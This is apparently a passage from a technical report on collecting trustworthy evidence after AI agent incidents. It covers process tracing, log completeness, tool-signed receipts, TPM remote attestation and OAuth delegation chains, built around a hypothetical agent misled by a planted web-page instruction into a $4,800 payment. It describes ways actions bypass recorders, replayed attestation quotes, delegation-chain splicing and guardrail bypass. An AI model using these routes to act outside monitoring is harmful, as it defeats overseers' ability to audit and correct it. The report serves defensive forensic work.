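The rule can still pick the wrong process when the monitor misses the right one. If B's download ended too quickly for the monitor to detect, the other agent's download would be the only candidate left, and ExecWeave would link it to B. Wong and Chen confirmed this failure by removing the true process from a test and leaving one incorrect candidate. A simpler rule that matched only the program's path did as well as ExecWeave's on their controlled cases.

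ExecWeave's portable monitor takes snapshots at intervals, so it often misses short processes. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. When it checked every 500 milliseconds, it caught none of 30, and it missed 17 of 30 even when the processes lasted about 263 milliseconds. The absence of a short process from such a record is therefore weak evidence that it never ran. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead trace the requests that processes make to the kernel, and this also shows which process opened a file.

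ExecWeave grades each finding by the weakest link in its evidence. Grade A requires a traced kernel request with an explicit causal label, while any finding that depends on an inferred link gets a D. The grade measures only the quality of the evidence, so a serious accusation can get a D.

Wong and Chen also ran one real test on Linux, using a group chat built in the AutoGen agent framework and a model running on the same machine. ExecWeave detected the connection to the model, but it linked all three agents to the same process. When agents share a process, kernel records can't separate one agent's actions from another's. A company that wants to use these records as evidence should run each agent in its own process, preferably under its own system account.

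### Events that nobody recorded

The hardest problem is completeness. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the record, from fidelity, whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An investigator can usually spot poor fidelity from empty fields, but an action that was never recorded leaves no entry to examine.

Signatures do not show that a log is complete, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a signed log contains two emails, both properly approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and the log omitted it. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so no test of the log alone can establish that the agent sent only approved emails.

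Comparison with a second record can reveal the difference, provided that the agent and its operator do not write that record. The investigator should look up each of the bank's payments in C's bill of execution to find omissions, and check each payment in the bill against the bank's list to find invented or failed ones. Zhao reports that *Hearsay* tested 28 omissions and fabrications inserted into agents' logs. A hash chain links each log entry to the one before so that later edits show. When it covered the harness's own log, it flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

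A mismatch between two records can have several causes. In Zhao's worked example, a signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. Separate accounts for people and agents would rule out the last explanation.

Crashes can also lose entries when nobody is dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that saves each decision about a tool call before sending the answer, and returns an error if it cannot save the decision. Shaw ran the service 70 times, injecting a fault such as a database crash, a network failure or a full disk in most runs. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the record. Shaw then let the database confirm each entry before writing it to disk. In five runs with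 crashes, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and the hash chain still passed every check.

The company also has to decide what happens when the service returns an error. The software that called it can refuse to run the tool, or run it and record that it ran without a decision. Refusal makes more sense for payments. For web searches, the record may be enough, since the investigator at least learns about the gap. The system Shaw tested ran the tool by default.

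A recorded decision does not prove that the action took place. Shaw counted 287 recorded requests whose clients never got an answer, and another 4,548 whose answers came after the client's two-second deadline. If those calls had been payments under the stricter setting, the record would show "allowed" for payments that never happened.

### Testing a proof that the record is complete

Shaw's experiment assumed that every tool call went through the service. *Bounded Agents* (2026) goes further and describes its record as complete, because its system saves the evidence before it lets an action run. That is true only if the agent cannot act outside the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a similar design, states that its recorder does not capture actions that bypass the gateway.

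*Proof of Execution* spells out what would prevent such actions. It describes a run with three linked objects.

- The contract states in advance whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and when the permission expires.
- The event stream is a signed list of what happened. Each event points to the event that led to it, and each action with an effect points to the gateway decision that allowed it.
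- The replay context contains what somebody would need to repeat the steps, including software versions, random seeds and copies of outside inputs such as web pages.

A program then checks that the contract was in force during the run, that an earlier permission covered each effect, and that no effect followed a refusal. It also checks that nobody changed or reordered the events and that the replay data match their digests. If C's permission covered payments only up to $500, a recorded payment of $4,800 would fail the check.

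The proof rests on seven assumptions. Nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same digest, and nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder. The other three concern how the company sets up the system: the event stream contains every effect, each step declares all its inputs, and the recorder's clock never runs backwards. Given an honest gateway and recorder, the chance that a run passes every check while breaking one of the promised guarantees is at most

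ε(missing events) + ε(undeclared inputs) + ε(clock errors) + a negligible amount for broken cryptography,

where each ε is the probability that the company's setup fails in that way. The formula gives no value for any ε. If staff often copy passwords into scripts, the chance of missing events could be large.

A lemma in *Proof of Execution* shows how to keep that chance small. For Priya's employer, it requires that one payment service hold the only credential the bank accepts, so that every payment goes through that service. Before each payment, the service must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. The recorder's signing key must also be safe, so that nobody can fake an acknowledgement. Under these conditions, the recorder saves an event for every payment before the payment is made.

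Suppose a developer copied the bank credential into a test script months ago, and an attacker now uses the script to pay $4,800. The bank accepts the payment, but the recorder receives no event. The event stream still passes every check because all the events in it are valid. *Proof of Execution* acknowledges this failure and counts it in the first ε. The employer would discover the payment only from the bank's records.

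If agent C can reach the bank without going through the payment service but has no credential, the bank refuses the request and the lemma still holds. The lemma fails if C can reach something that already has a credential, such as an old accounting server that pays any invoice sent from inside the company. C could then make a payment that bypasses the recorder, without a credential of its own. The employer has to find and close such routes, which is harder than protecting one key.

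The lemma also covers only lasting changes. B needed no credential to read the planted page, and reading it changed nothing, so B could have fetched it by another route without violating the lemma's conditions. To be sure of recording what agents read, the company would have to block the agents' machines from reaching the internet except through the gateway.

The prototype's tests do not settle these cases. The prototype rejected every gateway bypass and altered event stream in 10,000 trials of each attack, but the bypasses left events without a valid permission in the stream. A payment made with a leaked credential would leave no event to reject. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests using remote attestation to prove that the gateway runs the published software. This would make the gateway harder to tamper with but would not revoke a leaked key.

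### Receipts signed by the tool

The bank could also sign a receipt for each request with a key that the employer does not hold, as services do in Sello, the protocol in Figuera's paper. After handling a request, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public register. The owner finds the receipts by computing the digest of the access token that the agent used.

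If C's bill of execution lists one payment and the register holds two receipts from the bank for C's token, the bill omits a payment. C cannot hide the second payment by editing its own log, because it cannot remove the bank's receipt. The digests can also reveal altered entries. If C's log were changed to show a request for $480.00, the digest of that request would not match the one in the bank's receipt.

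Who signs a receipt matters more than how many parties sign it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes that the agent and the party that delegated the call both sign. In Priya's case, these would be C and A. Her employer runs both, so it could produce both signatures for a payment that never happened. The draft warns that two signatures under one operator are not two independent observers. Most of the seven other receipt schemes that Figuera compares have a similar weakness, because the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. In Signet, one of the seven, the tool server signs its responses with its own key.

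A service that does not issue receipts leaves a gap in the record, and a dishonest service could sign a false receipt. The register's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. The more immediate problem is Sello's adoption among services, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. For now, Priya's employer would have to rely on the bank's statement, downloaded by someone who has no control over the agents. The statement serves much the same purpose for payments, but many tools keep no comparable record.

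### What capture costs

| Source | What it measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Execution* | A gateway decision and a sealed event record | About 2.7 ms per run |
| Shaw | Saving each decision before answering | About 45% of the server's time per decision at low load |
| Figuera | Creating one receipt | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes, excluding the time to send it |
| Wong and Chen | Snapshots of processes and connections, plus file monitoring | 62.3% to 408.8% more running time |
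| Khan and Kumar | A log of events without their content | 20% of the size of the original logs |

These figures come from small tests, mostly on one machine, and measure different work. The few milliseconds that a gateway or a receipt adds would hardly be noticeable in most agent runs, because a model often takes seconds to respond. They can still be a large percentage of a short task. The 2.7 milliseconds in *Proof of Execution* added 65.9% to a task that took 4.1 milliseconds, but only 4.4% to a batch of 50 tasks.

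Volume could become a problem before delay does. The service that Shaw tested handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer before the slowest 1% took longer than half a second. It had to save that customer's entries one at a time because each entry contains a digest of the previous one. With four customers on separate chains, the service handled about 3.1 times as many decisions in total. A single purchasing team is unlikely to reach the limit, but a company with thousands of busy agents might need several chains.

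Process monitoring slowed jobs the most in relative terms. The 408.8% increase comes from a job that took only 0.09 seconds without monitoring, so much of it was probably start-up time. All three test jobs did constant file work and started other programs. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less, though Wong and Chen did not measure that.

A log takes little storage unless the company also keeps what the agent read. In *Proof of Execution*, a run with eight events took about 1.1 KB, but saving the inputs could make that 10 to 100 times larger. Those inputs can also contain secrets. Khan and Kumar found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Their own log contains no such strings, partly because it leaves out all prompts, messages and tool output. Priya's employer needs that text, so it should save the text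 with only the credentials replaced.

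## Keeping attestation results that can be checked later

A correctly signed record can still be false if someone replaced the software that wrote it. Remote attestation lets an investigator check what software a machine had loaded without relying on its owner's account.

The morning after the $4,800 payment, the investigator finds one attestation result, for the machine that ran agent A. It reads "unchanged" and dates from 08:00 on the day of the payment, six hours before Priya's message. Its value as evidence depends on how the verifier reached it and what else the company kept.

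### The roles in remote attestation

The general architecture is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published in January 2023. It divides the work of attestation among several roles.

| Role | Task | In Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces attestation evidence about its own state | The machine that ran agent A |
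| Verifier | Judges the evidence and signs an attestation result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The bank, when it decides whether to accept a payment |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the machine's security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The team that approved the harness |

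One organization can hold several roles. If Priya's employer owns the machine, runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the employer is largely judging itself, and an insurer would probably give the result less weight.

A result can reach the bank in two ways, and the choice affects who still has the evidence later. In the passport model, A's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows that result to the bank. The bank never receives the evidence, so an investigator has to ask the employer or the verifier for it. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. The bank could also keep a copy of the evidence.

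The architecture is designed for live decisions, such as whether to let a device onto a network. An investigator is in effect a relying party who arrives after the incident, when it is too late to measure the state the machine was in at the time.

### How a chip records what a machine loaded

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and keeps measurements in registers. A measurement is usually the digest of a component, such as the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system). Software can't write a value of its choice into a measurement register. It can only extend the register:

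new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose a register starts as 32 zero bytes, R₀, and the machine loads a bootloader with digest m₁ and then an operating system kernel with digest m₂:

R₁ = H(R₀ || m₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂)

R₂ depends on both digests and on their order. If the machine then loads and measures a malicious program with digest m₃, the register becomes R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃). To hide the program, an attacker would have to find a measurement x such that H(R₃ || x) = R₂, which is infeasible with a good hash function. Otherwise, the attacker would have to restart the machine, which sets the register back to zero.

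Because a register holds only one value, a mismatch shows that something differed but not which component. The investigator also needs the event log, which lists the measurements in order. They can repeat the hashing with the log's entries and check that the result matches the register's final value.

Birkholz and colleagues explain that the chip depends on another component to send it software measurements. Each layer therefore measures the next one before starting it. Permanent firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications. That last step is essential for an agent, because if the chain stops at the kernel, the result covers the operating system but not the harness.

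To report its registers, the chip produces a quote. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip hashes the selected registers together and signs the digest and the nonce with an attestation key that should never leave the chip. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. It checks the signature, and uses the endorser's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
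2. It checks that the nonce in the quote is the one it sent.
3. It compares the digest of the registers with the reference values.
4. It applies its appraisal policy, the rules that turn these comparisons into a judgement, and signs the result.

The nonce also helps date the quote. If the verifier sent the nonce at 07:59:58 and received the quote at 08:00:01, the chip signed the quote within those three seconds. The measurements in the quote can be much older, since a machine may take them when it starts and have them signed hours later. A register also stays the same if somebody alters a program in memory after the machine has measured it.

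Instead of using a nonce, the machine can add a signed timestamp if it has a clock that the verifier trusts. Or a separate service can regularly send out new identifiers, which machines include in their evidence until the next one arrives. These identifiers need not contain a time, so an investigator would need the service's record of when it sent each one.

### Tokens and grades

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standards-track RFC published in April 2025 by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a common format for attestation evidence and results. A token is a signed set of named claims, such as a nonce, a device's serial number, and the name and version of its software. A nonce must have at least 64 bits of randomness so that nobody can predict it.

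The format leaves most other decisions to its users, so two tokens that look alike can deserve very different levels of trust. No claim is mandatory in every token, and there are no set rules for turning evidence into a result. A verifier may reduce a long list of measurements to "pass" or "fail", or alter the claims it passes on. Lundblade and colleagues also allow devices to protect the signing key with only ordinary software.

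A relying party may want more than a yes or no from a verifier, for example so that it can allow payments only up to a limit. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded vocabulary for this. A verifier can judge up to eight aspects of a machine and gives each a numeric code. The codes fall into four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect) and none (it makes no judgement). The table gives some of the codes for four aspects.

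| Aspect | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executables | 2: only approved programs and files loaded, during and after start-up; 3: only approved programs loaded during start-up | 33: unrecognized programs or files in memory | 96: unacceptable programs or files in memory |
| Configuration | 2: known and approved | 32: has known vulnerabilities | 96: has unacceptable vulnerabilities |
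| Hardware | 2: genuine | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 97: not recognized, though it should be |
| Sourced data | 2: essential data came from machines that passed attestation | 32: data came from unattested sources | 96: data came from contraindicated sources |

The other four aspects are the identity of the individual device, its file system, and how well it protects its memory and its stored secrets from outsiders.

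The codes can matter more than the tiers. For executables, codes 2 and 3 are both in the affirming tier, but code 3 covers only start-up, and a harness usually starts later. Agent B would probably get a warning for sourced data on every run, because ordinary web pages come from unattested sources, so the warning would not help anyone find the page with the planted instruction.

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) puts these codes into a signed token called an EAR. The token must include the time of issue, the verifier's developer and software build, and an overall grade for each attester. The overall grade can't be better than the worst code. Both drafts come from an IETF working group, but these versions expired in November 2026.

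### What to keep so that somebody can repeat the check

Nobody can re-examine a "pass" on its own, because it would look the same if the verifier had a bug or the company had supplied a wrong reference value. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish what kinds of evaluation they perform, but leave proof of how a verifier reached a particular code outside the scope of their draft. The company therefore has to keep the inputs the verifier used.

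| Item | Why an investigator needs it | Place in an EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence, with its signature | To repeat the other checks | Optional field |
| Nonce, with the times it went out and came back | To rule out an old quote and date the signature | Optional fields for the nonce, none for those times |
| Event log | To find which component differed | No field of its own |
| Certificates for the attestation key, and whether any had been revoked | To confirm that the key belonged to a genuine chip | No field of its own |
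| Reference values | To repeat the comparison | No field of its own |
| Appraisal policy, in full | To see what the verifier checked and what it ignored | Optional field, for identifiers only |
| Verifier's version | To find out whether it had a fault that came to light later | Required field |

Fossati and colleagues want an auditor to be able to reconstruct the conditions under which the verifier made its judgement. Their token's field for raw evidence helps with this, but it is optional, so a company should require its own verifiers to include it.

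The company should save each item as it was at the time. If it releases a new harness the next morning and overwrites the reference values, an investigator who compares the 08:00 quote with the new values will find a mismatch even though nobody tampered with anything. Losing old values can also hide real tampering. Suppose a developer added a malicious harness's digest to the reference values on Monday and removed it on Wednesday. Only a copy of Tuesday's values would explain why the machine passed that day.

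Sokolov demonstrated such a repeat check. He published the evidence from his tests and a small program that checks the signature and compares the registers with the reference value. Anyone can use these to confirm the verifier's favourable result without trusting the verifier.

Stored raw evidence can reveal personal data or show attackers which outdated firmware a machine runs, so the company should restrict access to it. To keep the evidence checkable for years, the company will also need long-term signatures and storage.

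### Evidence from registration and from the moment of action

Many companies would attest a machine when they register an agent or issue its credentials, and reuse the result later. Birkholz and colleagues accept some reuse because it saves work, but warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. An investigator usually needs to know the machine's state when the agent acted, while evidence from registration shows its state when the company decided to trust it.

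Voit and colleagues describe a way to connect the two. In Priya's case, the bank would send its own nonce before accepting a payment at 14:07. C's machine would sign that nonce together with a digest of its morning attestation result and any newer measurements. The bank could then confirm that the same machine was still signing and calculate how old the result was.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, an earlier paper by Sokolov, ties a quote to a single action. It uses an action evidence package, which is a signed record of an action, its inputs and tool calls, who authorized it, and its outcome. The machine computes a digest of the outcome, and the chip signs it with the nonce and the registers. If someone later changed "$4,800" to "$480" in the recorded outcome, its digest would no longer match the one in the quote.

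The verdict classifies the action as authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate, and the machine as attested, contested or expired. An ordinary log would miss the combination of an authorized action and a contested machine, because the record looks clean even though the machine's software did not match the reference values. Sokolov ran four tests, all with an authorized action.

| Test | Verdict |
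|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the register that stands for the model | Contested |
| An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| An altered outcome presented with a valid quote | Rejected |

The method worked as designed, but the tests used an emulated TPM, a simplified verifier and an invented record. A stand-in digest took the place of a real model file's hash. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well real hardware would resist an attack.

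In his later paper, Sokolov replaced the simplified verifier with the open-source Project Veraison. He also extended a register with the digest of the outcome instead of signing it alongside the nonce. Veraison rated the correct record as affirming. When he swapped the outcome, the overall grade was contraindicated, although the code for executables was 33, which is normally only a warning. A quote with one altered byte got the same overall grade but a code of 99, for a failed signature check. An investigator with only the overall grade could not tell a swapped outcome from an altered quote.

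The register method would be harder to use in practice than in Sokolov's test, where the reference value already included the digest of the correct outcome. A company can't know its agents' outcomes in advance, so it would have to calculate a new reference value from the record after every action. Each outcome also extends the same register, so anyone checking the tenth outcome since a restart would need the first nine in order.

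Neither method shows that the recorded outcome is true. C's software writes "paid $4,800" before the chip signs anything, so the investigator still needs the bank's record.

### A verifier that accepted old quotes

While running these tests, Sokolov found a fault in the Veraison verifier, which has a separate module, called a scheme, for each type of evidence. Veraison sends a nonce for each session and copies it into the result, which makes the result look fresh. But the TPM scheme he was using, tpm-enacttrust, never compared this nonce with the one inside the quote.

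An attacker could therefore capture one good quote, alter the machine and submit the old quote again. The signature would still be valid and the registers would still match, so Veraison would rate the machine as affirming.

Sokolov's fix adds one line of code that passes the quote's nonce to the appraisal policy, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. He then tested a patched copy of Veraison. It graded a quote as affirming when he submitted it in its own session, and as contraindicated when he submitted the same bytes in a new session.

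Sokolov also read the code of four other schemes. Veraison's second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, had the same omission, though he did not run it. The three schemes for other hardware all compare the nonces. He again used an emulated TPM, but this doesn't weaken the finding because the fault is in the verifier's code.

Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. In July a contributor proposed a change that passes on the quote's nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy that compares the nonces, so a company using this scheme should check that its own policy compares them.

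An investigator can't establish freshness from the nonce in an older result from either TPM scheme. If the company kept the raw quote and the session's nonce, the investigator can check whether the quote contains that nonce. The EAR draft has separate optional fields for the nonce the verifier was given and the nonce it found in the evidence, which would allow the same comparison.

### Behaviour, hosted models and stolen keys

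According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), attestation can prove an agent's initial state, including its code, prompt, model and tool definitions. Once the agent starts carrying out its plan, its behaviour can no longer be predicted from that state. For example, Agent B's machine could match every reference value while B's model followed the instruction planted in the web page, because the page was not part of the measured state.

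The Coalition for Secure AI lists as an open problem how to withdraw an agent's privileges automatically when injected text changes what the agent is doing. It does recommend starting each run from a verified image in a fresh container or small virtual machine, then destroying that environment when the run ends. The attestation evidence would then be about as old as the run, which might be minutes instead of hours. But destroying the environment would also erase the agent's memory, so the harness would have to send its records elsewhere before then.

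Hosted models are another gap, because the employer's chip cannot measure the provider's computers. A good result for A's machine can show which harness sent a request, but not which model answered it. A company that runs its own model gets evidence about that model only if it has the machine measure the model file.

Trust in attestation results also depends on the attestation key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false measurements that pass every check. Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, are isolated areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read, but Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *VET Your Agent* that enclaves remain vulnerable to key extraction. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks, including TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys.

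A physical attack requires access to the machine, so this risk matters most when the machine's owner is a suspect. If the employer rents the machine from a cloud provider, the employer's staff probably can't reach the hardware. If the machine is in the employer's server room, an investigator working for the bank should ask who had access to it. The investigator should also check whether the chip maker has since revoked the key or reported a weakness in that model of chip. Someone who stole the key could sign a new quote containing an old nonce, so a copy of the original quote held outside the company would be valuable.

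### Proofs that rely less on the operator

Grigor and colleagues treat whoever runs the agent's machine as the main adversary. In their system, VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof to expect from each.

For a hosted model, they recommend a notarized transcript. The agent's software and an independent notary set up the encrypted connection to the provider together, so that neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the data exchanged but cannot read the data. The agent's operator can later reveal chosen parts of the transcript, and anyone can check that those parts belong to a real exchange with the provider's server. An option with less overhead is to route requests through a proxy in an enclave, which signs what passes through it. The proxy handles the text unencrypted, so it is better suited to public data.

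Either method could help show what was on the page that B read. Northgate Parts might deny that its page contained the instruction and accuse the employer of making up the saved copy. A notarized transcript would show that Northgate's server had sent the instruction. The page might be too large to notarize, since the notaries in the tests accepted at most 16 KB or 64 KB of downloaded data per session, and many web pages are larger.

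VET does not protect against replay, so an operator could present an old proof as new. The operator can also withhold unfavourable proofs. The notary has to be honest, and so does the provider, because a transcript shows that the provider's server answered but not which model it used.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove a narrower claim, that a particular guardrail ran before an agent responded. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls against safety rules. The developer loads a public guardrail into an enclave, which measures it, and then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured. For each response, the enclave can sign a document containing the guardrail's measurement and a digest of the input and the response. A user compares the measurement with one calculated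 from the public code.

In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 attempts with a modified guardrail, all 100 with an altered document and all 100 with an altered response. But a guardrail can run and still miss unsafe content, as Llama Guard 3, one of the two that Jin and colleagues used, identified only 54% of the unsafe examples in their data. A dishonest developer can also study the public code to find inputs that get past the guardrail. And if the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts and other text that cannot run as a program.

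| Method | Added delay | Other cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy in an enclave | About 1% to 20% | The proxy handles unencrypted text |
| Notarized transcript, first message | About 15% to 80% | Needs an honest notary |
| Notarized transcript, 32nd message | 1.9 to 7.9 times the normal response time in total | Same |
| Proof of guardrail | 34% on average | A server at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times the price |

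Notarizing a transcript takes longer as a conversation grows because the software resends the whole conversation with each message. Grigor and colleagues describe the total response time as typically less than three times the normal one, but by the 32nd message four of the five models they tested exceeded that. Their trading agent took 5.8 seconds per decision with notarized model calls and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. Either time would be acceptable for an agent that makes only occasional decisions, such as a purchasing agent that places a few orders a day.

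### What agent A's 08:00 result excludes

The investigator should first find out what "unchanged" means. If the verifier compared the machine with approved reference values, it means the measured software was the approved software. If the verifier only compared the machine with the previous day's quote, a machine altered a week earlier would also be "unchanged".

If the comparison was with approved values, the verifier checked the nonce and the key was safe, the result makes it much less likely that A's machine had loaded an altered version of a measured component by 08:00. That includes the harness if it was measured.

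It doesn't show what happened in the six hours before Priya's message or during the run. Somebody could have replaced the harness at noon. The investigator may be able to narrow this gap by taking a new quote before anyone restarts the machine. TPM quotes include a count of restarts. If the count and the registers match the raw quote from 08:00, the machine has not restarted or measured anything new since then. A match would make a replaced harness unlikely, provided the kernel measures each program as it starts, but someone could still have changed something directly in memory. If the company kept only the word "unchanged", the investigator has nothing to compare the new quote with.

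The result also covers only A's machine. B read the planted page and C made the payment, so if B and C ran elsewhere, the payment tool on C's machine could still have been tampered with. The result doesn't cover the model's provider either. Even fresh, favourable results for all three machines at 14:07 would not show whether anyone had authorised C to pay $4,800.

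## Recording who delegated what to whom

If Priya's employer runs all its purchasing agents under one service account, a software login not tied to any particular person, the bank's log reads "purchasing-bot paid $4,800" no matter who started the payment. Such arrangements are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat them as identities of their own. Other organizations let agents use a person's login, which can mislead an investigator even more. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes production systems with a person's credentials, leaving logs that implicate that person.

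CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) addresses this by giving each agent its own identity and two separate sets of rights. An agent's own rights apply whoever it is working for. Its delegated rights come from someone else, and the credential for them should identify both parties, so C's credential for this order would contain "agent C" and "Priya". Authority must never widen as one agent passes it to another, a rule known as attenuation. CoSAI also wants every service along the way to check the authority, including the last one, where the action takes effect.

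### What an exchanged token can show

Many companies already have software that can put both identities into one credential. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for letting a program use a service on somebody's behalf. The program presents a token, usually a signed piece of data, with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) describes how an authorization server, which issues tokens, exchanges one token for another. The program sends a subject token, which identifies the person it works for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will do the work.

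If the program sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies Priya, and the bank can't tell that an agent is using it. If the program also sends an actor token, the server can, depending on its policy, issue a token about Priya with an "act" claim that identifies the agent.

When A passes the payment to C, the server can nest one "act" claim inside another. In simplified form, C's token would look like this:

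```json
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": "18:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, Priya. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, C, and the inner "act" identifies an earlier actor, A. B is missing because it passed no authority to C.

Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The bank could refuse the payment because of the token's scope or because C is the current actor, but not because A appears in the chain.

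The history also omits most of what an investigator needs. The nested claims identify actors but contain no limits or expiry times, so if A could spend $500 and C somehow received a limit of $5,000, an investigator could not see the change from the token. An exchange also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so C's token may keep working if Priya's is later revoked.

The authorization server signs the whole token once, and A signs nothing. The token is therefore evidence that the server recorded a delegation by A, which is weaker than evidence from A itself. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft that would add signed evidence for earlier steps, notes that without such evidence, anyone relying on the chain depends on the current issuer to have preserved it faithfully. In a dispute between Priya and her employer, the employer may well run that issuer.

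*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up with no named author, explains how even an uncompromised server can issue a false history. An attacker who controls A and has stolen agent D's credential can have A send the server Priya's token as the subject and D's credential as the actor. Both are valid, and the standard does not require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server then signs a token that records Priya's authority as passing through A to D, even though D has only ever worked for the finance director.

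The write-up also counts cases in which D willingly hands over its credential. These are less convincing as false histories, because D has then arguably joined the chain. An optional "may_act" claim in Priya's token offers some protection by identifying who may act for her, so the server can refuse anyone else.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the "act" claim and adding a list with one record for each delegation. Each record identifies the two agents and the time, and can include the limits that applied. The authorization server must sign every record. Liu and colleagues recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a dishonest server can't invent a delegation alone. The second signature adds little if the employer controls both keys. Receipts that A and C both sign have the same weakness.

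### Grants that a verifier can check offline

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes the Agent Delegation Chain, a format in which the limits at every step are sent with the request. Each grant is a signed token containing the operations it allows, any limits on them, its expiry time, its position in the chain and a fingerprint of its holder's key. To make a payment, C would present A's grant as well as its own. The verifier does not need to contact the authorization server.

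Every grant after the first also contains a digest of its parent, the grant above it:

parent digest in grant i = SHA-256(header of grant i−1 || "." || contents of grant i−1)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The header and contents are the exact encoded bytes that the parent's signer signed. C can't present its grant under a different parent that allows $5,000, because that parent would have a different digest.

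Given a chain of grants and a requested action, the verifier makes eight checks and refuses the action at the first failure:

1. **Signatures.** Verify the signature on every grant. The first grant must verify under a root key that the verifier already trusts.
2. **Parent digests.** Compute the digest of each parent and compare it with the one in the child.
3. **Depth.** Confirm that the grants are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the chain is no longer than the first grant allows.
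4. **Attenuation.** Confirm that each grant's scope and limits fall within its parent's.
5. **Time.** Confirm that every grant is in force now and that none expires later than its parent.
6. **Possession of the key.** Confirm that the presenter holds the private key that matches the last grant, using a signature made for this request.
7. **Revocation.** For each grant that refers to a status list, confirm that the list does not show it as revoked.
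8. **Permission.** Confirm that the last grant allows the requested action, within every limit.

Under the fourth check, a child must repeat each of its parent's limits at the same value or a tighter one, because a missing limit would mean no limit. B's grant would therefore have to include the $500 payment ceiling even though B can only read web pages. A verifier must refuse the action if it does not recognize a type of limit.

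The authority that C really has, its effective authority, is whatever all the grants in its chain allow:

E = S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Sᵢ is the set of actions allowed by grant i, with its limits and expiry time, and ∩ means the actions that both sets contain. If A may read and pay up to $500 until 18:00, and C may pay up to $500 until 14:30, then E contains only payments of up to $500 until 14:30.

When every grant stays within its parent, E equals Sₙ, the last grant's authority, so the eighth check needs only that grant. If a grant exceeds its parent, the verifier rejects the chain, but an investigator can still calculate E to find how much authority properly reached the agent. For example, if C's grant allowed $5,000 under A's $500 limit, E would still be $500.

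The signatures use public keys, so a bank can check a grant without being able to create one. Asor contrasts this with macaroons, an older type of token whose permissions a holder can also narrow offline. Verifying a macaroon requires the same secret as creating it, so a bank that accepted macaroons could have forged the grant it later showed to an investigator.

The Asor draft requires a trusted root key for the first grant but does not specify whose key must sign the later ones. If a verifier accepted any valid signature, somebody with a copy of A's grant could write themselves a child grant, include the correct parent digest and pass all eight checks. A company using the format should require each grant to be signed by the holder of its parent grant or by an issuer the verifier trusts.

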